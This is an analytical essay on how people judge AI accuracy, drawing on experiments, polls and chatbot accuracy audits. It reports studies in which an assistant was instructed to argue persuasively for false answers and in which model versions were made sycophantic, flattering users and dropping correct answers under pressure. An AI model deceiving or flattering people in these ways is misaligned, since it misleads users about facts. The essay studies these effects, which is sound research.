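People often judge how difficult an AI's task was by how hard it would be for a person, whereas they usually don't know how difficult a day's weather was to forecast. Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss found in *Human Learning about AI* (2025) that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after it fails a task that humans find easy than after it fails one that humans find hard. In a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, participants similarly thought a model was less accurate when its errors were on items described as easy than when they were on items described as difficult or impossible.

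Giving a lot of weight to one failure on an easy problem works well when judging people, because someone who can't add two-digit numbers almost certainly can't do calculus. Suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 40% and 90%. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak and then fails an easy problem, the probability that they are weak rises from 50% to 95%. If they fail a hard problem instead, it rises only to 69%.

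An AI may not fail most often on the tasks people find hardest. Suppose a good system fails 10% of tasks and a poor one 30%, however easy people find the tasks. If the system is equally likely to be good or poor at first, any failure should raise the probability that it is poor to 75%. A person who judges a failure on an easy task as they would a student's will be 95% sure that the system is poor.

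The same mistake can make people overrate AI. The strong student solves 60% of hard problems and the weak one 10%, so a student who solves a hard problem has an 86% probability of being the strong one. When an AI solves a hard problem, the probability that it is a good system should rise only to 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). Someone who sees an AI answer a law exam question may conclude too quickly that it will do simple bookkeeping correctly.

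When the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI, people are right to learn more from its failure on an easy task than on a hard one. But human and machine difficulty have clearly differed in the past, as when language models that could summarize long texts failed to count the letters in common words. Researchers call this uneven pattern the "jagged frontier". Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared a model's confidence with people's on ten images and found two on which the model had low confidence and people had medium to high confidence. Ten images and one briefly trained model are weak evidence about how often this happens.

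Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks also make people use an AI tool less. They recruited 577 US adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant watched a tool attempt ten diagrams from text instructions. The researchers randomly set the number of failures at one, three or five, and placed them on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Before each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents for a correct guess. At the end they saw a summary that included the tool's error rate.

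Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. Because the bid decides whether people buy but not how much they pay, they do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of succeeding, and does not mind risk, should bid 30 cents.

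| Hypothesis | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | Average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors | Yes |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | 23 cents against 25 (p = 0.16) | No |
| The effect of easy errors is larger when there are several | Slightly smaller, if anything (p = 0.73) | No |
| Three easy errors are about as bad as five hard ones, or worse | Within the allowed margin (p = 0.016) | Yes |
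| One easy error is about as bad as three hard ones, or worse | Just short of significance (p = 0.050) | No |

Anthis and colleagues offer only weak evidence that three easy errors are about as bad as five hard ones. They counted easy errors as "about as bad" if bids after them were less than 5 cents higher than bids after two additional hard errors. But two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents overall, so easy errors would probably have met this standard even if people treated easy and hard errors exactly alike.

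The results may differ from those of Raux and Dreyfuss because Anthis and colleagues measured bids rather than beliefs. They also surveyed people before and after the task about how useful they expected AI to be, and easy errors lowered those expectations somewhat more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). The diagrams also came roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to see. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones could bid low on the simple ones and high on the rest, leaving the average bid unchanged.

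Bids depended on difficulty only among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, they bid less if the errors had been on easy diagrams. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It would make sense if these people could compare the tool only with human abilities.

### Memory bias or reasonable updating?

These experiments can't show much about memory, because participants had little time to forget. In the Wharton experiments, participants chose a forecaster soon after the practice forecasts, and Anthis and colleagues told their participants the error rate as a percentage before they bid. Any loss of trust came mostly from how people interpreted errors they still knew about.

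The bids look more like reasonable caution than an exaggerated memory of errors. If bidders did not mind risk, their average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents would imply that they expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had actually succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the diagrams. If errors counted four times as much as successes, as in the illustration of the recall model, people would expect success rates of 69%, 37% and 20%, a much steeper decline than in their bids.

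The farmer's formula for learning from experience fits better. Suppose someone began as if they had already seen the tool succeed 9 times in 23 tries. After watching ten more tries, they would expect a success rate of 55%, 48% or 42%, depending on the results. This is only a loose check, because a formula with two adjustable starting numbers can fit many sets of three bids. The bids may also be low because participants disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write instructions.

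Reasonable updating explains less of people's behavior in the Wharton experiments. People lowered their opinion of a weak model more than of a strong one, as they should. But many then bet on a forecaster with a worse record, and overconfidence in themselves seems to be part of the reason. In one admissions experiment, all 206 participants saw both their own results and the model's. The researchers paid some of them for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. This group was more confident in its own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67) and less likely to choose the model, although both groups were about equally confident in the model.

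In the snow experiments, students saw six forecasts in a row from each named provider, and their trust drifted significantly in only one of 24 such runs. They seem to have judged each forecast separately, without building up distrust. But Burgeno and Joslyn also cite a 2012 study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which errors continued to lower trust long after the forecasts had become more accurate. People may have remembered the errors, or their trust may have lagged because they gave old forecasts as much weight as new ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to bring people back weeks later and ask how many errors they remember.

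## Experiments that compare people's confidence in AI answers with whether the answers are right

In the experiments described so far, researchers showed people the correct results, so they could see each mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a drug's side effects usually sees only its answer. In most of the experiments below, people overrated AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they judged it mainly by its memorable failures.

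### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from three AI models were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

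The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text, so the probability it gives to the letter C can serve as its confidence in answer C. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw none of these probabilities and could judge only from the wording.

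The calibration gap is the difference between the error in people's confidence and the error in the models' own confidence. To measure each error, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If people's confidence in a group of answers averages 90% and only 60% are right, the error for that group is 30 points. For GPT-3.5, people's average error was about 29 points. The models' own confidence had a much smaller error in every case. On the multiple-choice questions, most of people's error came from overestimating the models' accuracy.

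The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Questions | Score, model's own confidence | Score, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
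| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who thought they knew a topic well were not significantly better at judging the answers on it.

People probably overrate AI less in everyday use than the calibration gap indicates. The researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many on which the model was close to guessing. The models therefore answered only 50 to 63% correctly, fewer than they would have in an ordinary sample. A participant who knew exactly how accurate GPT-3.5 usually was would still have looked overconfident.

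Newer models would also change the result. GPT-4o later correctly answered 81% of a large set of questions in English from the same exam collection, and models from late 2026 are stronger. People who gave today's models the same ratings might be about right, or even too cautious. The discrimination gap is more likely to persist, because it arises when readers don't know enough about the subject to check an answer.

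### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a similar phrase, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence closely followed the opening phrase. It also rose with the length of the explanation, even though the extra text did not help them judge whether an answer was right. The discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

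The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as ratings of an "I am not sure" answer when the model's confidence was low. Both gaps were considerably smaller in these ratings. This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant that always worded its answers this way.

Matched wording also did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if they can find a better one. Across these experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

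Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has given an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports that answer. They tested neither idea.

### Confident wording in several languages

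Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often confidently worded answers are wrong. They prompted GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". On average, 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The averages for the two Llama models were 39% and 49%.

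The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. On average they relied on 65% of the confident openings. The researchers multiplied this reliance rate by GPT-4o's error rate to estimate how often a confident answer would be both wrong and believed.

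| Language | Relied on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong (GPT-4o) | Wrong and believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging protected Japanese readers less than it might have, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese.

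The estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. It is debatable whether people relied on GPT-4o too much. If 15% of its confident answers are wrong, it makes sense to accept one without checking whenever a mistake would be less than about seven times as bad as the trouble of looking it up. The argument that people relied too much is much stronger for the smaller Llama model, since about half of its confident answers were wrong. Participants couldn't tell from the wording which kind of model they were dealing with.

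### Errors that nobody notices

Under the recall model, people will overrate a source if they notice too few of its errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models produce invented facts in the same fluent, often confident prose as true ones, so users can mistake polish for reliability.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychology students would notice when an assistant kept giving them wrong answers. The students answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether it was right or wrong.

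In one experiment with 420 students, some had an assistant that gave the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others had one that gave the wrong answer each time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the other half never did. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation, excluding those who received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

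| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the assistant any less persuasive.

In two smaller experiments, one with feedback and one without, students afterwards rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong.

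| First four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Students without feedback rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other two assistants, but they could not distinguish the one that was wrong half the time from the one that was always wrong. The first conversation was about a question on which the student already had a firm view, and the assistant did not yet have a track record. It persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students were least sure about, true and false arguments were equally persuasive. People may therefore notice errors mostly on subjects where they need the least help.

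These assistants differ from ordinary ones because the researchers told them to persuade and allowed them to make things up. An ordinary assistant that is wrong may hedge or contradict itself, which would make its errors easier to spot. But its errors may also be subtler than defending the wrong side of a two-way choice.

Other recent work finds that people can partly detect false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as clearly more accurate than answers the AI had made up (hallucinations). The difference was nearly a quarter smaller among people with a strong need for definite answers. Participants thought the answers from a system that refused some questions were no more accurate than those from a system that never refused.

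Even when a model's response corrects a mistake, readers may miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested corrections that were indirect or mixed with agreement. English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of statements before and after reading a model's response. Most forms of correction did not reliably convey that a false statement was inaccurate.

### A numerical example

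Real conversations give an idea of how large the effect could be. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 for how skilfully the person used the AI, whether the AI failed at some point, and whether the conversation contained any visible sign of the failure. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers per 100 conversations.

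| Per 100 conversations | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24 | 64 |
| Failures with no visible sign | 20.5 | 14 |
| Failures with some visible sign | 3.5 | 50 |
| True success rate | 76% | 36% |
| Success rate if only visible failures count | 96.5% | 50% |

If the least skilled users noticed only the visible failures, they would think the AI succeeded almost every time, when it succeeded about three times in four. Even if they gave each failure they noticed four times the weight of a success, as in the earlier illustration of the recall model, they would put the success rate at 87%. With the same weighting, the most skilled users would put it at 20%, well below the true 36% for their group.

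The AI failed the most skilled users more often partly because they gave it harder tasks. The difference in visible failures also comes partly from how the data was labeled, since pushing back against the AI counts as a sign of skill and also makes a failure visible. Someone who notices a mistake and closes the window without comment leaves the same transcript as someone who never noticed. The true gap between what the two groups notice is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table. The newest model in the data is GPT-4.1 mini, and newer models should fail less often on the same tasks.

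People don't necessarily judge a model's reliability more accurately as the model improves. If its obvious mistakes disappear first, the remaining errors will be the ones users are least able to spot.

### Flattery

A model is sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy to agree with its users or praise them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how users rate sycophantic assistants. They made four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, one instructed to flatter mildly, and one instructed to flatter strongly. All four scored 53 to 54% on a set of difficult exam questions, but they responded very differently when a simulated user kept pressing them to accept a wrong answer.

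Each of 200 people then talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version's average rating was than the accuracy-first version's, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
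|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | | |
| No special instructions | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Ratings of the ordinary version and the flattering ones did not differ significantly, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite flattering. In a separate test, the ordinary version agreed with the user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time.

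The ratings show that satisfaction scores are a poor guide to accuracy, but the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers or believe that flattering assistants are more accurate. The policy questions had no correct answers, and the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so participants may have disliked its tone.

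Flattery could also make errors harder to notice, because a user who hears the assistant agree with their mistaken belief has no reason to check it.

### From one ability to another

Nobody can test an AI system on everything, so people guess what it can do from the few things they have seen it do. To measure how they guess, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants to estimate the chance that an AI model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks.

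For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, which is reasonable because an AI's knowledge of a television comedy is little evidence of its skill at arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People appear to learn more from an AI's failures than from its successes.

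People can become overconfident in a model after seeing it solve a hard problem. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. People who try the first model use it only for arithmetic and always get right answers. People who see the second model solve multivariable calculus assume it can do all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of the answers they get will be wrong, even though the second model is more capable.

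To look for this effect in real systems, the researchers compared the beliefs BERT predicted with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users willing to rely on a model when they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right. It matched them worst for users who required 99%, scoring 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

The second ranking is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. Scores near 0.38 mean that, on average, people would give any of the models a slightly more than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The models differ by only about a point, and the researchers used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could be due to chance. GPT-4 is also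 several generations old.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expect an AI that is better at one task to be better at others. In January 2023 they had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. The third of participants who never saw the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8.

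The other participants saw both real scores after every set. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each topic, but participants thought the AI's scores on the four topics were much more closely linked than a person's. After the first round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

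This study came soon after ChatGPT's release and used older, weaker models. Expecting an AI to beat an ordinary person at trivia by three questions in 12 was a mistake then, but is probably an underestimate for a leading model now. The expectation that an AI will be similarly good at different tasks may last longer, and it is still a poor guide because AI ability is uneven across tasks (the "jagged frontier").

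Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, used a mathematical model to study how such misjudgments could affect a worker's output. The worker has limited time and decides how much effort to put into each project that an AI helps with. A worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI can then lower the worker's total output. A worker who underrates it puts in too much, so output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. These results come from a model without human participants, so they show only that the effects are possible.

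### Time saved

People also overestimate how much time AI saves them, even though they could time themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total, using short tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window.

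| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. The time saved with AI was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier tasks people were 10 seconds slower with it. Much of the time with AI went to writing the request, which people may not count when they imagine using it.

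Experience with AI did not correct the mistake. In the third study, some people had to use AI for their first two tasks, while others worked alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while the others chose it for 27.7%. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that doing the tasks alone was faster, although working alone saved about seven seconds on average. They had no timed comparison to learn from, just as Jones and colleagues' students had no correct answers to learn from.

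Experienced software developers made a similar error in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which Qi and Wang describe. They expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, but the work had taken them 19% longer with the tools.

The measured time savings are among the results least likely to hold for late 2026. The developers used early-2025 tools, and Yu and colleagues tested only tasks that take less than five minutes, in a chat window where people had to type or paste each request. On long tasks that a current AI system can finish alone, the savings may be large, and people could even underestimate them. Neither study can show whether people have become better at judging the time they save.

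## Deployed AI systems: measured performance beside opinion polls

People mostly overrated the AI answers they read in experiments, but in opinion polls they mostly say they doubt AI. These findings can both be true because participants in the experiments judged particular answers, while poll respondents judged AI in general, which many of them have never used.

To show that the public underrates or overrates a system, researchers need to compare how often people think it is right with how often it is right, on the same scale. The Hong Kong surveys come close to allowing this because interviewers ask residents what share of forecasts are accurate, a question that pollsters who study AI almost never ask.

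### AI weather forecasts

In 2026, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults about physics-based forecasts and forecasts that AI might produce in the future. The rounded results below come from the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* and a longer article, *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*.

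| | Physics-based forecasts | Possible AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rated them accurate | about 78% | about 45% |
| Did not know how accurate they were | under 1% | about 20% |
| Would be confident making weather-related decisions with them | about 80% | about 40% |

People who answered "don't know" account for part of the gap in perceived accuracy. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% (45 / 80) expected AI forecasts to be accurate, compared with 79% for physics-based forecasts. Excluding the "don't know" answers reduces the gap from 33 percentage points to about 23.

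TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* gives higher confidence figures, 87.7% for physics-based forecasts and 49.4% for AI. The two accounts probably group the answers differently, but the gap is about 40 points in both.

The public ranks AI forecasts below physics-based ones, but ECMWF's AI model has smaller errors than its physics model on most measures. The comparison is loose, though, because the Met Office asked people about future forecasts, and it does not yet issue forecasts that come solely from AI models.

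Remembered errors can't explain the low rating, because hardly any of the respondents can have knowingly used an AI forecast. Edward Pope, who led the study, describes the public's attitude as "rational scepticism" in the absence of direct evidence. Under the farmer's formula for learning from experience, someone who has seen no forecasts from a source likewise has only a starting guess to go on. People have had decades to improve their starting guesses about physics-based forecasts.

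But the starting guess was lower than the evidence warrants, and it probably reflected a general view of AI more than a judgment about weather forecasts. About 45% of respondents expected AI to be accurate for daily weather, and about 45% for severe weather. A well-informed person would rate AI models highly for everyday forecasts but be more careful about severe weather, because some models make hurricanes much too weak.

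The result seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' experiments, in which people who had seen no errors gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to other people's guesses. Here the alternative was another computer forecast, from a service that people already knew and mostly thought accurate. The word "AI" may also bring chatbots to mind, while "algorithm" does not.

Specialists have better reasons for caution. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (October 2026) lists evaluation choices that can change whether AI or physics models look better. Developers train most AI weather models on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Scoring forecasts against the same reconstruction favours the AI models, because physics models are not designed to reproduce it. Scoring forecasts with the error measure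 that an AI model was trained to minimize gives that model a similar unfair advantage. Results also depend on whether an "extreme" means a record, a value in the top few percent or anything above a fixed threshold.

Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, write that nobody has yet made a proper, in-depth assessment of AI forecasting models. This objection is weaker for hurricane tracks, because the NHC scores official forecasts and AI models against the same best track. In 2025, DeepMind's model did better than the official forecasts at most lead times.

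The Met Office plans to repeat the survey. If people doubt AI forecasts only because they haven't used them, the gap should narrow with experience, and faster than it would for chatbots, because anyone can check a forecast by looking outside. But the Met Office expects to blend AI with physics-based models. People who receive a blended forecast can't tell which part made it right or wrong, so they may never get the experience needed to test this explanation.

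People's actions may also differ from their stated confidence. After a red warning for extreme heat in June, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about the warning and 97% of those had acted on it. That means 93% of people in the area acted, more than the 80% who say they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts. However, people tend to overstate how responsibly they behaved, and a heat warning calls for easy precautions that make sense even to someone who doubts the forecast.

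### What pollsters ask about AI

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) includes one of the poll questions closest to measuring perceived accuracy. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press news agency and the research organization NORC, interviewed 1,036 US adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026 and asked how confident they were that information from AI is "reliable and factual".

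| Confidence that AI information is reliable and factual | October 2023 | Summer 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very confident | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat confident | 33% | 30% | 41% |
| Not very or not at all confident | 61% | 64% | 49% |

The share of people with at least some confidence rose from 35% to 50% in two years, much more than each poll's margin of error of about four points. The 2023 figures are slightly less comparable because AP-NORC asked only about chatbots that year, with ChatGPT and Bing Chat as examples. AI models became much more accurate over the same period, so opinion moved in the right direction. More people also started using them, and the poll can't show which change contributed more to the rise in confidence.

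AP-NORC also asked how often the results of AI chat programs are "based on factual information". In 2026, 2% said always, 14% often, 43% sometimes, 21% rarely and 19% never. The combined share for "always" and "often" was 16%, double the 8% in 2024. That was close to the 18% for media reporting and above the 10% for debates between political candidates.

These answers can't be turned into an estimate of accuracy, because nobody knows what share of results a respondent means by "sometimes". If "often" means 80% of the time, "sometimes" 50% and "rarely" 20%, the average respondent thinks about 39% of chatbot results are factual. If the words mean 90%, 70% and 30%, the average is about 52%. The two sets of numbers are equally plausible. A result can also be "based on factual information" and still be wrong, for example if a chatbot quotes a real law that has since changed.

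NORC asked 1,090 US adults a similar question about trust in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Five percent had a lot of trust in the information AI provides, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none at all. Answers depended heavily on how often people used AI in their personal lives.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|
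| Daily | 21% | 80% | 2% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 1% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 43% |

Multiplying the columns shows that about four in five of the people with no trust at all had never used AI in their personal lives. Like the Met Office's respondents, most of them can't be basing their distrust on wrong answers they received themselves. They may have heard about wrong answers given to other people, or object to AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

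The table also shows that daily users trust AI more than occasional users do, though they must have met far more wrong answers. This counts only weakly against the idea that people judge a source by how many errors they remember, because people who trust AI are also likelier to use it every day. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. Daily users may also be overconfident if they seldom notice the errors. A single poll is consistent with all of these explanations.

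The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, provides the clearest sign that polls measure something besides accuracy. In its July 2026 online survey of 5,154 US adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost the same share as in late 2024. But over that period the share fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

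Democrats and Republicans use the same chatbots, so accuracy is unlikely to explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. Politics is a likelier cause, since a Republican administration took office between the two surveys and its members have been close to parts of the AI industry.

The Rutgers researchers also asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Respondents averaged 48% correct, about what they would get by guessing. Using AI every day seems to have taught people very little about it. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents.

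People may also think AI is accurate and still not want it to make decisions. More than a quarter of the Rutgers respondents used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Someone who thinks AI is right 95% of the time could reasonably use it for recipes but not for parole decisions, because a wrong parole decision can keep a person in prison for years.

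Other well-known polls are further still from accuracy. Here is what their authors asked about:

- Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures trust by asking people whether they trust each AI brand to do the right thing.
- A CNN poll reported by Good Morning America found that 69% of Americans trust AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey found that 51% of US adults expect AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years, and 12% expect it to help. Someone who thinks chatbots are always right could still worry about other people using AI to make fake videos.
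- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 30-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 59% of people agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous.

Some researchers ask about accuracy but combine the answer with others. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, averages people's agreement that AI will be accurate, good for most people and safe to use. A person who thinks AI is very accurate and very dangerous can get the same middle score as a person with no opinion on either.

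Respondents may not have the same technology in mind. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were named by 29%, robots or science fiction by 8%, images and videos by 7%, and search engines by 3%. Any poll about "AI" averages opinions of all of these.

Pollsters seldom ask people to estimate accuracy as a percentage, partly because companies want to know whether customers like them and governments want to know whether voters want regulation. Many people also find percentages hard to give, though the Hong Kong Observatory's pollsters have asked for them since 1989.

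### Graded tests of chatbots' answers

Benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions and programming tasks. A few organizations have instead graded chatbots on the kinds of questions people ask them in everyday life.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the largest such test of news answers. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

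An answer with every fact right but a poor citation could count toward the 45%, so the 20% is closer to what most people mean by "wrong". The graders also knew they were grading AI, and their employers compete with chatbots for audiences. The study has no baseline like the one for hurricane forecasts, because nobody gave the same questions to a newspaper reader with a search engine and graded the answers the same way. The tests date from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

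The BBC published an audience survey at the same time. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. About 80% of the graded answers had no major accuracy problem, so the other two-thirds of adults look too sceptical if accuracy is the only standard. But if people also expect sound sourcing and a fair separation of fact from opinion, their doubt looks sensible, because only 55% of answers met that standard.

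Before the November 2026 US elections, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the practical details of voting, which have clearer right answers. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

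A poll about chatbots in general hides differences as large as these. If one voter used ChatGPT and another used Claude, and each judged perfectly from the answers to questions like those in the test, one would say that chatbots are right about 90% of the time and the other about 67%. Each would be correct about the chatbot they used, but not about chatbots as a whole.

An average accuracy of 86% seems to match the answer "often" in the AP-NORC poll, which only 14% of respondents chose (another 2% chose "always"). This is at best weak evidence that most Americans underrate chatbots, because the poll covered every subject and the test covered only voting rules. Voting rules are probably harder than most subjects, because they differ between states and change from one election to the next, and a chatbot trained on last year's rules will repeat them fluently.

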